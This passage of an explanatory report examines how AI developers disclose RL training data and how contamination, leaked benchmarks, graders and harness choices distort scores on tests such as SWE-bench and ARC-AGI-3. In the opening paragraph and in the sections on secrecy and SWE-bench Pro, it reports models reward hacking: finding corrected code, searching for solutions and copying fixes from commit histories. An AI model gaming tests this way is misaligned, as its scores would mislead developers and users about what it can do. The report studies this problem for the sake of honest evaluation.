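The quality of the graders is just as hard to see from outside. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the corrected code in a later version of the same software project. Suppliers revise graders many times to prevent it. Someone who read only the prompt for a bug-fixing task wouldn't know whether the model had learned to fix the bug or to find the corrected code.

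### What the leading developers say

System cards usually describe the training data in a few sentences. The descriptions in the cards for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would fit almost any large language model. Anthropic writes that it trained Claude Fable 5 on a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI writes that it trained GPT-5.6, like its other models, on "diverse datasets".

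Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* is a little more specific. Google says that its RL methods can use "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". Proofs were therefore probably among the tasks, but Google doesn't say how many there were, how advanced they were, or whether a program or another model graded them.

Developers sometimes disclose more elsewhere. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model received "targeted training for professional environments". In a safety overview of the model, OpenAI attributes part of its improved alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits what its developer intends) to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". Outsiders therefore know that Astra's graders differ in some way from those of earlier models.

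Knowing what a developer left out of training can be more informative than knowing what it included. According to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cybersecurity tests. We would expect this if performance depends on distance from the training data, but the two models may differ in many other ways. Opus 5 may also have learned relevant skills from ordinary programming tasks.

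OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. Those tests can't have been in the training data, although similar tasks may have been.

### Open weights and open data

Developers that release their models' weights often describe RL in more detail. In its V3.2 report, DeepSeek gives totals of more than 1,800 environments and about 85,000 prompts for agent tasks. About 50,000 of the prompts are for search and about 25,000 are for fixing software, so users can tell that search was a large part of the agent training. But DeepSeek didn't release the tasks, so nobody outside the company can check what they contain or how well the graders work.

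Such counts are hard to compare between companies. MiniMax reports that it trained its M2.5 model in hundreds of thousands of real-world environments. Alibaba reports 20,000 for Qwen3-Coder, but that is how many its system could run at once, possibly including many copies of the same task. A company that counts each software project as an environment will also report far more than one that builds a few detailed office programs with hundreds of tasks each.

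A few developers publish their RL data. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 with its weights, its training code and the data for every stage, including RL. The RL prompts cover mathematics, programming, following precise instructions and general chat. Anyone can count the prompts, search them for prompts similar to their own, and read the code that scores the answers.

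Researchers can use Olmo 3 to study distance from the training data in a real language model instead of a toy one. It is less useful for learning what commercial developers do, because its largest version has 32 billion parameters and its RL data are mainly single questions, with little that resembles the simulated workplaces in Barber and Denain's FAQ. We also can't infer from Olmo 3's data whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on a certain kind of problem.

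### How the transparency index scores developers

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades developers on how much they publish. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But companies also tended to score poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

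The index can be strict about wording. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed", although Google had mentioned instruction, human-preference and tool-use data. The graders objected that Google had used the words "for example", which left it unclear whether the list was complete. This matters to anyone trying to work out what a model hasn't practised, because a kind of task left off an incomplete list may still have been in the training data.

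### Does European law reach RL data?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they have to follow. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

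The rule applies to RL data. The Commission says a summary should cover every stage of training, "from pre-training to post-training". The section on synthetic data includes AI feedback in reinforcement learning as an example, and the section on "other sources" includes data that people generate for RL. A developer that buys tasks from a supplier also has to give a general description of private datasets from third parties.

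However, the form requires very little detail about any of this. It has no field for an environment's tools, starting state or grader. If another AI model generated synthetic data or feedback, the developer has to name or describe that model but doesn't have to explain what the model rewarded. For the total amount of text, the developer ticks one of three boxes, the largest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". The Commission states that developers don't have to give the exact mix of sources.

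A developer could therefore comply by writing that it had commissioned tasks to improve its model's office skills. In the notation used earlier, the form requires a rough description of some of the kinds x, but not their shares p(x).

The omission is deliberate. The Commission wrote the form mainly for people exercising their legal rights, such as authors who want to know whether a company used their books. It decided to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". That is a reasonable compromise for copyright, but an outsider would need the protected information to judge how far a request is from the training data.

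#### What the published summaries contain

In January 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for the summaries this rule requires and found none from the large developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. By December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still seemed to lack a required one.

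OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The closest passage describes data that OpenAI and its vendors create to improve the model on "a wide variety of tasks". For example, OpenAI says experienced professionals helped produce data that represent real knowledge work. It also used other models to generate examples where training data were scarce, for purposes including reasoning, coding and safety. OpenAI doesn't name the professions or say how it scored the model's work.

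Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training data. Preference data record which of several responses a person or model judged best. The summary doesn't describe the prompts or mention environments. Anthropic also says that it obtained private datasets covering "diverse domains and content types". These could include purchased tasks, but the description is too general to tell.

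Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists "reinforcement learning data" without describing them. It adds that private third-party datasets cover subjects including educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics. It covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from the original model to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in a single document. Models released months apart likely had different RL data, but the summary wouldn't show the differences.

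The AI Accountability Lab gives the three summaries a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues developed the grading method, which checks up to 242 items, scores each 0, 0.5 or 1, and weights them by importance. The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it used only licensed data, for which the form requires very little information. Since the form has no questions about graders or the mix of tasks, a developer could get the highest grades and still reveal almost nothing about RL.

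Some developers haven't even supplied details that the form clearly asks for. For instance, it requires a list of the web domains from which a developer collected the most material, but in August 2026 the lab found that none had named specific websites. Citing the news outlet Euractiv, the lab says the EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers comply. Stricter enforcement could make the summaries more complete, but the Commission would have to change the form to get detailed information about RL.

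### California's law

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish information about their training data since January 2026. Johnston explains in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that they must state, among other things, where each dataset came from, who owns it, and how many data points it has and of what kind. He argues that Anthropic and its competitors aren't taking the law seriously. Judging by its style, he thinks an AI model wrote all of Anthropic's disclosure, though that wouldn't make the content false.

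The law also applies to fine-tuning, but its wording suits collections of text better than environments. If a developer trains a model on 300 tasks in one copy of a spreadsheet program, with eight attempts at each task, the "number of data points" could be 1, 300 or 2,400. On a natural reading, a grader isn't a data point.

xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case went on. The dispute concerns training datasets in general, so even a final ruling for the state might not settle how much developers have to say about their RL tasks.

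### Why developers keep the data secret

Competition is the most obvious reason for secrecy. A good set of tasks is expensive to build, and a list of them would show competitors which products a company plans to improve next. But this is a weaker reason to hide tasks that suppliers sell to several companies, because some competitors already have them. It's also a weaker reason to hide general descriptions than to hide the tasks themselves. DeepSeek, for example, published the approximate mix of its agent tasks without releasing any of the environments.

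Contracts can also be an obstacle to releasing the data. A developer that paid four or five times the normal price for exclusive rights has little reason to share what it bought, and a software company may not want a partner to release a working copy of its product. Neither concern would necessarily stop a developer from publishing how many tasks of each kind it used.

The risk that models will game the tasks and graders is a stronger argument for keeping them private. Once they are on the web, a model can find the answers with a search tool or learn them in pretraining, so solving a task no longer shows that the model can do the work. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that models already cheat, for example by searching for a solution. Ai2 accepts this risk with Olmo 3, but it has less to lose than a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on environments.

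Developers could reduce the risk by publishing only the kinds of task, their approximate shares, the tools and the general method of grading, or by showing the full data to outside evaluators in confidence. Disclosing that 5% of the tasks involved spreadsheets would not enable a model to cheat on a particular spreadsheet task.

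## What does a benchmark score show when the training data are hidden?

In a made-up example, two models both score 80% on a public test of bug fixing. One developer trained its model on many kinds of programming work, and that model scores 70% on a new kind of bug. The other developer trained its model on thousands of near-copies of the test problems, and that model scores 30% on the new bugs. The public score doesn't show which training a model had. Someone who thought either kind of training equally likely would reasonably guess 50% for the new task, which is 20 points off for both models.

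There are at least three ways training can raise a benchmark score without improving the model's other work as much. One is contamination, where the training data contain the test problems or close copies of them.

Another is training on the same kind of task with different problems, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task". This is legitimate, since a developer who wants a model to fix bugs should train it to fix bugs, but it makes a comparison misleading if one model has had much more of this training than the other. Their remedy is to give every model the same training on the task before comparing them. This requires permission to fine-tune the models, and it measures how they perform after that extra training rather than as customers get them today.

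Training can also fit a model to its harness, the software that supplies its tools, manages its context and passes on its actions. A model trained in one harness may do worse in another, even on the same task.

### What checks for contamination can find

Developers look for contamination by comparing their training data with the tests. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared each of 1,535 training tasks with each of 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The check covered only the wording of the tasks, not the answers or scoring criteria.

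Simpler checks look only for matching strings of text. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research showing that these checks can miss a paraphrased test problem or a dataset derived from the benchmark. Removing duplicates therefore doesn't catch all contamination. It also isn't meant to catch practice on different problems of the same kind, and it has no bearing on the harness.

Outsiders can't run these checks and have to look for traces in the model instead. A membership-inference test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. If a model assigns a much higher probability to the exact wording of a test problem than to faithful paraphrases, the original was probably in its training data. But many commercial developers don't release these probabilities. The test can also be wrong, because a common phrase may be probable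 for other reasons and a text that the model was trained on only once may leave no detectable trace.

These tests are even less suited to RL. GRPO doesn't train the model to predict the wording of the task, so a model could be trained on a test problem many times without getting much better at reciting it. A membership-inference test also checks for only one particular text, so it can't detect training on a thousand similar problems.

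### Does it help to train on the test itself?

Benchmark designers often divide a collection of problems into a training set and a test set. Developers may practise on the first but not the second, and a good score on the second is supposed to show that the model has generalised. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked how much this separation matters by breaking the rule on purpose. They trained one copy of a model with GRPO on the training set and another on the test set, then tested both on the test set. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

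| Benchmark | Before training | RL on the training set | RL on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

They express the difference as an "Oracle Performance Gap":

(score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set.

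The gap is only 0.16% for GSM8K. Results were similar with a smaller model, a Llama model and another RL algorithm, and in several other subjects. Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping the test problems out of training is no longer enough to show that a model has generalised.

But the near-zero gap may be partly because GRPO isn't good at memorising answers. The copy trained on the MATH test set still got a quarter of those problems wrong, so its score is unlikely to be the highest that cheating could achieve. If so, the gap is partly good news, because it suggests that the gains on the training set came from something more general than remembered answers.

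For comparison, the researchers also used supervised fine-tuning and found a large gap on MATH between a copy trained to imitate worked solutions to the training problems (42.0%) and one trained on the test set (64.2%). But both did worse than the original model, so this training had damaged the model in some way and isn't a good standard for judging RL.

The study does show the limits of a random split. If the training and test problems come from the same collection, the distance between their distributions is about zero. A good score then shows that the model can solve new problems from that collection, but is weak evidence of how it will handle requests further away. A developer can also raise the score without using the test set, since RL on only a tenth of the MATH training set brought it to 73.6%.

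*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents learn from experience in business tasks, faces the same problem in dividing its tasks between training and testing. If the training tasks demonstrate the procedure that the test requires, an agent may improve just by reusing a template. If the training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies which parts of each test the training tasks prepare for. When a commercial model's RL data are undisclosed, nobody outside the company can specify which parts of a test its training prepared it for.

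#### Testing further from the training problems

Chen and colleagues propose three kinds of test that a random split leaves out. One separates problems by difficulty. They trained five copies of a model, each on a different level of MATH problems. The copies' average scores were nearly the same, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the copy trained on them beat the average of the others by 9.1 points. The equivalent lead on the easiest problems was 2.6 points. Some of this lead could come from memory, because the researchers tested each copy on the same problems they had trained it on. Training on hard problems also helped with easy ones more than training on easy problems helped with hard ones.

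Another test varies distance directly. The researchers gathered 44,785 problems and measured how similar they were in meaning, using a model that converts text into numbers. They trained on 2,000 problems that were close together, then tested on five groups of 80 at increasing distances. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the original model, in percentage points:

| Model | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
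|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

This is fairly direct evidence for the distance account, although a difference of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80. The steady decline in both models is more convincing than the loss at the end. The measure compares the meaning of the texts, so it could still place two problems close together when they need different answers, as with the car wash and the coffee shop.

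The last test changes a rule of mathematics and asks the model to follow the new one. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the changed ones. In one example, it used the standard order of operations instead of the new one. Chen and colleagues overstate this result when they call it "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. A model that only recited the usual rules wouldn't get 41% of the changed problems right, and the changed problems may simply be harder.

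### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the old code and a description of the problem, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advises developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark and gives two separate reasons.

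One difficulty is that many of the benchmark's tests are broken. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the problem description doesn't mention. One imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function any other name. Other tests check for extra features that the description doesn't ask for. About 82 problems are flawed, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

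The other reason is that models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, changing its approach between turns. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when the prompt identified it only by its number in the benchmark.

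Broken tests lower scores, while exposure to the problems raises them and can help a model pass even a broken test. For example, a model that has seen the original fix may know which function name the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software version that introduced the parameter.

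OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its problems during training. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. The examples also don't show at which stage of training the models memorized the problems, though pretraining is an obvious possibility because the projects are public.

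#### The replacement had problems too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, after its questioning found fewer and milder cases of exposure there. It later audited that benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company withdrew its recommendation.

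The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to the news site NeuronFeed. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. This doesn't prove that it had memorised them, because "broken" also covers tasks whose tests check too little and can accept a wrong solution.

The Decoder also reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of earlier and later changes. These models could find the answers during the test, so removing the problems from the training data wouldn't have prevented the copying.

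### ARC-AGI and practice on a puzzle format

The ARC-AGI benchmarks were designed to resist memorisation. In the first two versions, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of the puzzles but scores models on others that it keeps private.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports signs that the puzzles had affected training. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a prompt that showed the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. A model picking two different colours at random from the ten available would get both right about once in 90 tries.

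Chollet and colleagues infer that ARC data are well represented in the model, but they say they can't determine whether this happened by accident or on purpose, or how much it helped. The colour code is public, so the model could have learned it from web pages about the puzzles without seeing any private puzzle.

A developer could also train a model on puzzles much like the private ones without seeing them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a method in which a model invents and solves new puzzles in the same style, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a private one may be very similar to one the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally". The colour names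 fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that had only read about the public puzzles.

#### A version built to be different

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark in which models mistook new games for Tetris or Pong, has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the foundation deliberately made unlike the public ones. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the level score is

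min(1.15, h / a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25% on that level.

The foundation also tested how well specially made harnesses carry over to other games. It hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The model could evidently handle the first game when given the right strategy, but the strategy that people had built into the harness didn't help with the second.

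When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best official score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives two explanations. One is stronger logical reasoning, which ARC Prize credits for the result. The other is that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games, since it finished Opus 5 after the format became public, although nobody has shown that it did.

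Results from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give some support to the second explanation. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with Claude Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre. However, a difference on one game could be chance, and a private test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

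### Why did GPT-6 Astra score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the same private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

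| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two well-known scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, come from different effort settings. The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100 for the 62.7% run.

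OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI considers the higher score more realistic because, it says, it trains its models with these features and uses them in ChatGPT. A test without them would then understate the performance its customers get.

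ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The harness also allows a fair comparison between companies. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, nevertheless accepts general settings that any customer can use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes these settings from harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark.

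Distance from the training data may explain part of the gap. If Astra was trained with retained reasoning, the Standard harness is an unfamiliar format for it. But that harness also gives the model less access to its earlier reasoning, which could lower the score of even a model trained in that harness. The two scores aren't enough to separate these effects. One way to separate them is to train a copy of the model in the Standard harness and measure how much of the gap remains.

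The row for no reasoning effort is puzzling. A model with reasoning off should have little hidden reasoning to keep, but the Provider Adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Perhaps compaction caused most of the gain, or perhaps the setting doesn't switch reasoning off completely. We can't tell because ARC Prize tested compaction and keeping the hidden reasoning together.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did too, and points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement that the choice of harness can't explain. It could come from better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both.

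Other tests at the launch showed more uneven progress. According to The Next Web, Astra matched its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index, doing better on long office tasks but worse on banking support and scientific programming. The exact ranking went out of date the next day, when Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with one that had harder tasks and more private tests. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it is AGI.

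### What private and new tests can fix

If the problems are unpublished, or were written after the model's training ended, the model can't have memorised them. This removes the main exposure problem in SWE-bench Verified, provided the problems don't leak and aren't copies of older ones. ARC Prize calls the games it uses to test commercial models "semi-private" because running a test sends them to the developer's servers.

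Keeping a test private doesn't prevent a developer from training a model on the same kind of task. In the example of the two models that both score 80%, a private set of similar bugs could give the same misleading result as the public one. To avoid this, the private problems would also have to differ from the tasks the models were trained on. ARC Prize can make its private games unlike its public ones, but it can't ensure that they differ from games a developer has invented in secret.

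Private tests are also harder to audit. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tests and the original fixes. When the problems are secret, users have to trust the owner to find such faults.

Each score a developer sees reveals some information about a test, even if the questions are secret. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same hidden test as a separate route to contamination. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on a private test of 100 questions, and each version has a true success rate of 50%. Chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, so if the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the score will be about 9 points above the true success rate, even though nobody outside the testing organisation has seen the questions.

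## Can performance on an unfamiliar task be predicted without the training data?

A user who doesn't know what a model was trained on can still base a prediction on the model's past performance, the difficulty of the task, other models' results on it, or the model's confidence. Researchers have tested most of these, though often on older models and on tasks that look like ordinary benchmark questions.

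### Can people tell where a model will fail?

Most users rely on their own judgement to predict how a model will perform. Someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem will probably trust it with an easier one, because that inference works for people. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks from two older benchmark collections. People saw what a model got right or wrong and judged where else it would succeed. Their judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict, but didn't match how the models behaved. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

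For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 5. People trust a weak model with only 10 questions, and it gets 9 right, for a total of 9 − 5 = 4. A stronger model impresses them, so they trust it with 50 questions. It gets 40 right, for a total of 40 − 50 = −10. The stronger model scores lower, even though it may be better at every question, because people no longer avoid the ones it gets wrong.

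Other studies of that period were also discouraging. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) review several of them in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. In a forecasting game by Nicholas Carlini, people were only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right. A 2024 paper in *Nature*, also by Zhou and others, found that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve the problem either, since longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the answer was correct.

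All this evidence is about models from 2024 or earlier. Wu and colleagues used requests with impossible premises to show that in 2026 strong models still failed at things people find easy, but they didn't ask anyone to predict the failures.

### Predicting from what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues then tried to improve on human intuition with ADeLe, a method that rates each question on the abilities it requires. ADeLe is the strongest alternative to the distance account because it predicts success from a kind of difficulty, without using any information about the model's training data.

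They rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five are for knowledge of different fields. The other two are volume, based on how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, or how uncommon the task is. Ratings run from 0 to "5 or above". With each level, the number of people needed to be 95% sure that at least one succeeds grows roughly tenfold, reaching about 1,000 at level 3. They also gave each question a separate number for how hard its answer is to guess.

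Rating so many questions by hand would take too long, so GPT-4o rated them using written instructions. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people.

#### One model's success curve

To measure Llama-3.1-405B's ability in the natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues kept only the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was rated higher than scientific knowledge. They worked out the share of correct answers at each level and fitted a curve of the form

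P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d))),

where d is the demand level, a is the model's ability and k sets how steep the curve is. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. For Llama, a came out at 4.3. With k set to 1 for simplicity (they fitted it to the data), the curve gives these predictions:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 96% | 91% | 79% | 57% | 33% |

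Unlike an average score, the ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of these questions right. If somebody added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions to the test, Llama's score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

#### How accurate are the predictions?

For each of 15 models, the researchers trained an "assessor", a small program that uses a question's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer it correctly. They compared it with two assessors that work from the question's text. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words, and the other is a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters.

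Their main measure is AUROC. Take one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. An average benchmark score also gets 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance. To see how well the assessors handle unfamiliar material, the researchers left whole tasks, or whole benchmarks, out of the assessors' training. These are the averages, with more weight on the stronger models:

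| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings tell successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model does, but their performance drops less on new benchmarks. They are also better calibrated there. Their predicted success rates differed from the real ones by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

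An assessor with an AUROC of 0.75 can help a company decide which of thousands of requests a person should check. It is less useful to somebody with one important request, because when it compares a request the model would get right with one it would get wrong, it ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

The benchmarks were new to the assessor, but Zhou and colleagues chose published ones, and the language models may have been trained on many similar questions. The experiment shows that performance on one kind of question can be predicted from performance on another, but not how well this works on tasks far from a model's training data, because nobody measured that distance.

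The predictions worsened more for some models than for others. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for the reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues say that the test had too few very hard questions to challenge the best models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC also fell from 0.81 to 0.68 for a small reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, which got only 56% of the questions right. It fell less, from 0.86 to 0.80, for Llama-3.2-90B, which got 65% right.

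The reasoning models had all either gone through RL or been trained to imitate a model that had. Perhaps their success depends more on which tasks that training covered, which the ratings can't capture. But this is only a guess, because they differ from the other models in many ways and all date from early 2025 or before.

#### Is it difficulty or familiarity?

Distance from the training data doesn't seem to explain performance by itself. If it did, most of an assessor's predictive power should come from the atypicality scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature* under the same title, tested assessors that used only some of the scales. On new benchmarks, an assessor with only atypicality, volume and guessability had an AUROC of 0.64. One with all the other scales reached 0.73, almost as good as the full set.

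So one can predict a good deal about performance without considering how familiar a question is. This counts against a version of the distance account in which difficulty doesn't matter. Familiarity may still matter, though, because atypical questions also tend to get high ratings on the other scales, which can stand in for atypicality. The atypicality rating is also only GPT-4o's judgement of how common a task is in places like the internet and textbooks, and contains no information about RL environments.

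"Difficulty" here is measured on separate scales rather than as one overall impression. These scales predicted success much better than a single rating from 1 to 5, which the researchers had GPT-4o give each question. A single impression of difficulty combines demands that a model may meet very unevenly, which may help explain why human intuition does so badly. According to Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, the Harvard study that popularised the word "jagged" found that how hard a task seemed to people didn't track whether AI could do it.

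#### A formula with a flaw

The *Nature* version also has a formula that needs no trained assessor. For each of the 18 scales, it takes the difference between the model's ability and the question's demand and turns it into a probability, σ(a − d), with the curve above and k = 1. It then combines these with g, the chance of guessing the answer:

S = [ (σ₁^r + … + σ₁₈^r + g^r) / 19 ]^(1/r).

The best results came with r = 0.25, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. The average AUROC was then 0.76, but the researchers measured the abilities on the same collection of questions, so this wasn't a test on new benchmarks.

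The formula can rank questions reasonably well and still give bad probabilities. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it gives a model a 90% chance of success if the model's ability is three levels above the demand on every scale. If the ability is instead three levels below the demand on one scale, the formula still gives 80%, because the other scales outweigh that one. But if that ability is essential, the model should do little better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues offer the formula as one simple option among many and acknowledge that trained assessors are better calibrated.

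#### Where demand ratings fail

Some failures don't depend on the question's demands. Two wordings of the same question usually get the same ratings, so the method can't predict that a model will answer one correctly and not the other. The person or model rating the question also has to identify what it requires. If GPT-4o missed that the car has to be at the car wash, it would rate the question as an easy one about distance, and the method would predict success.

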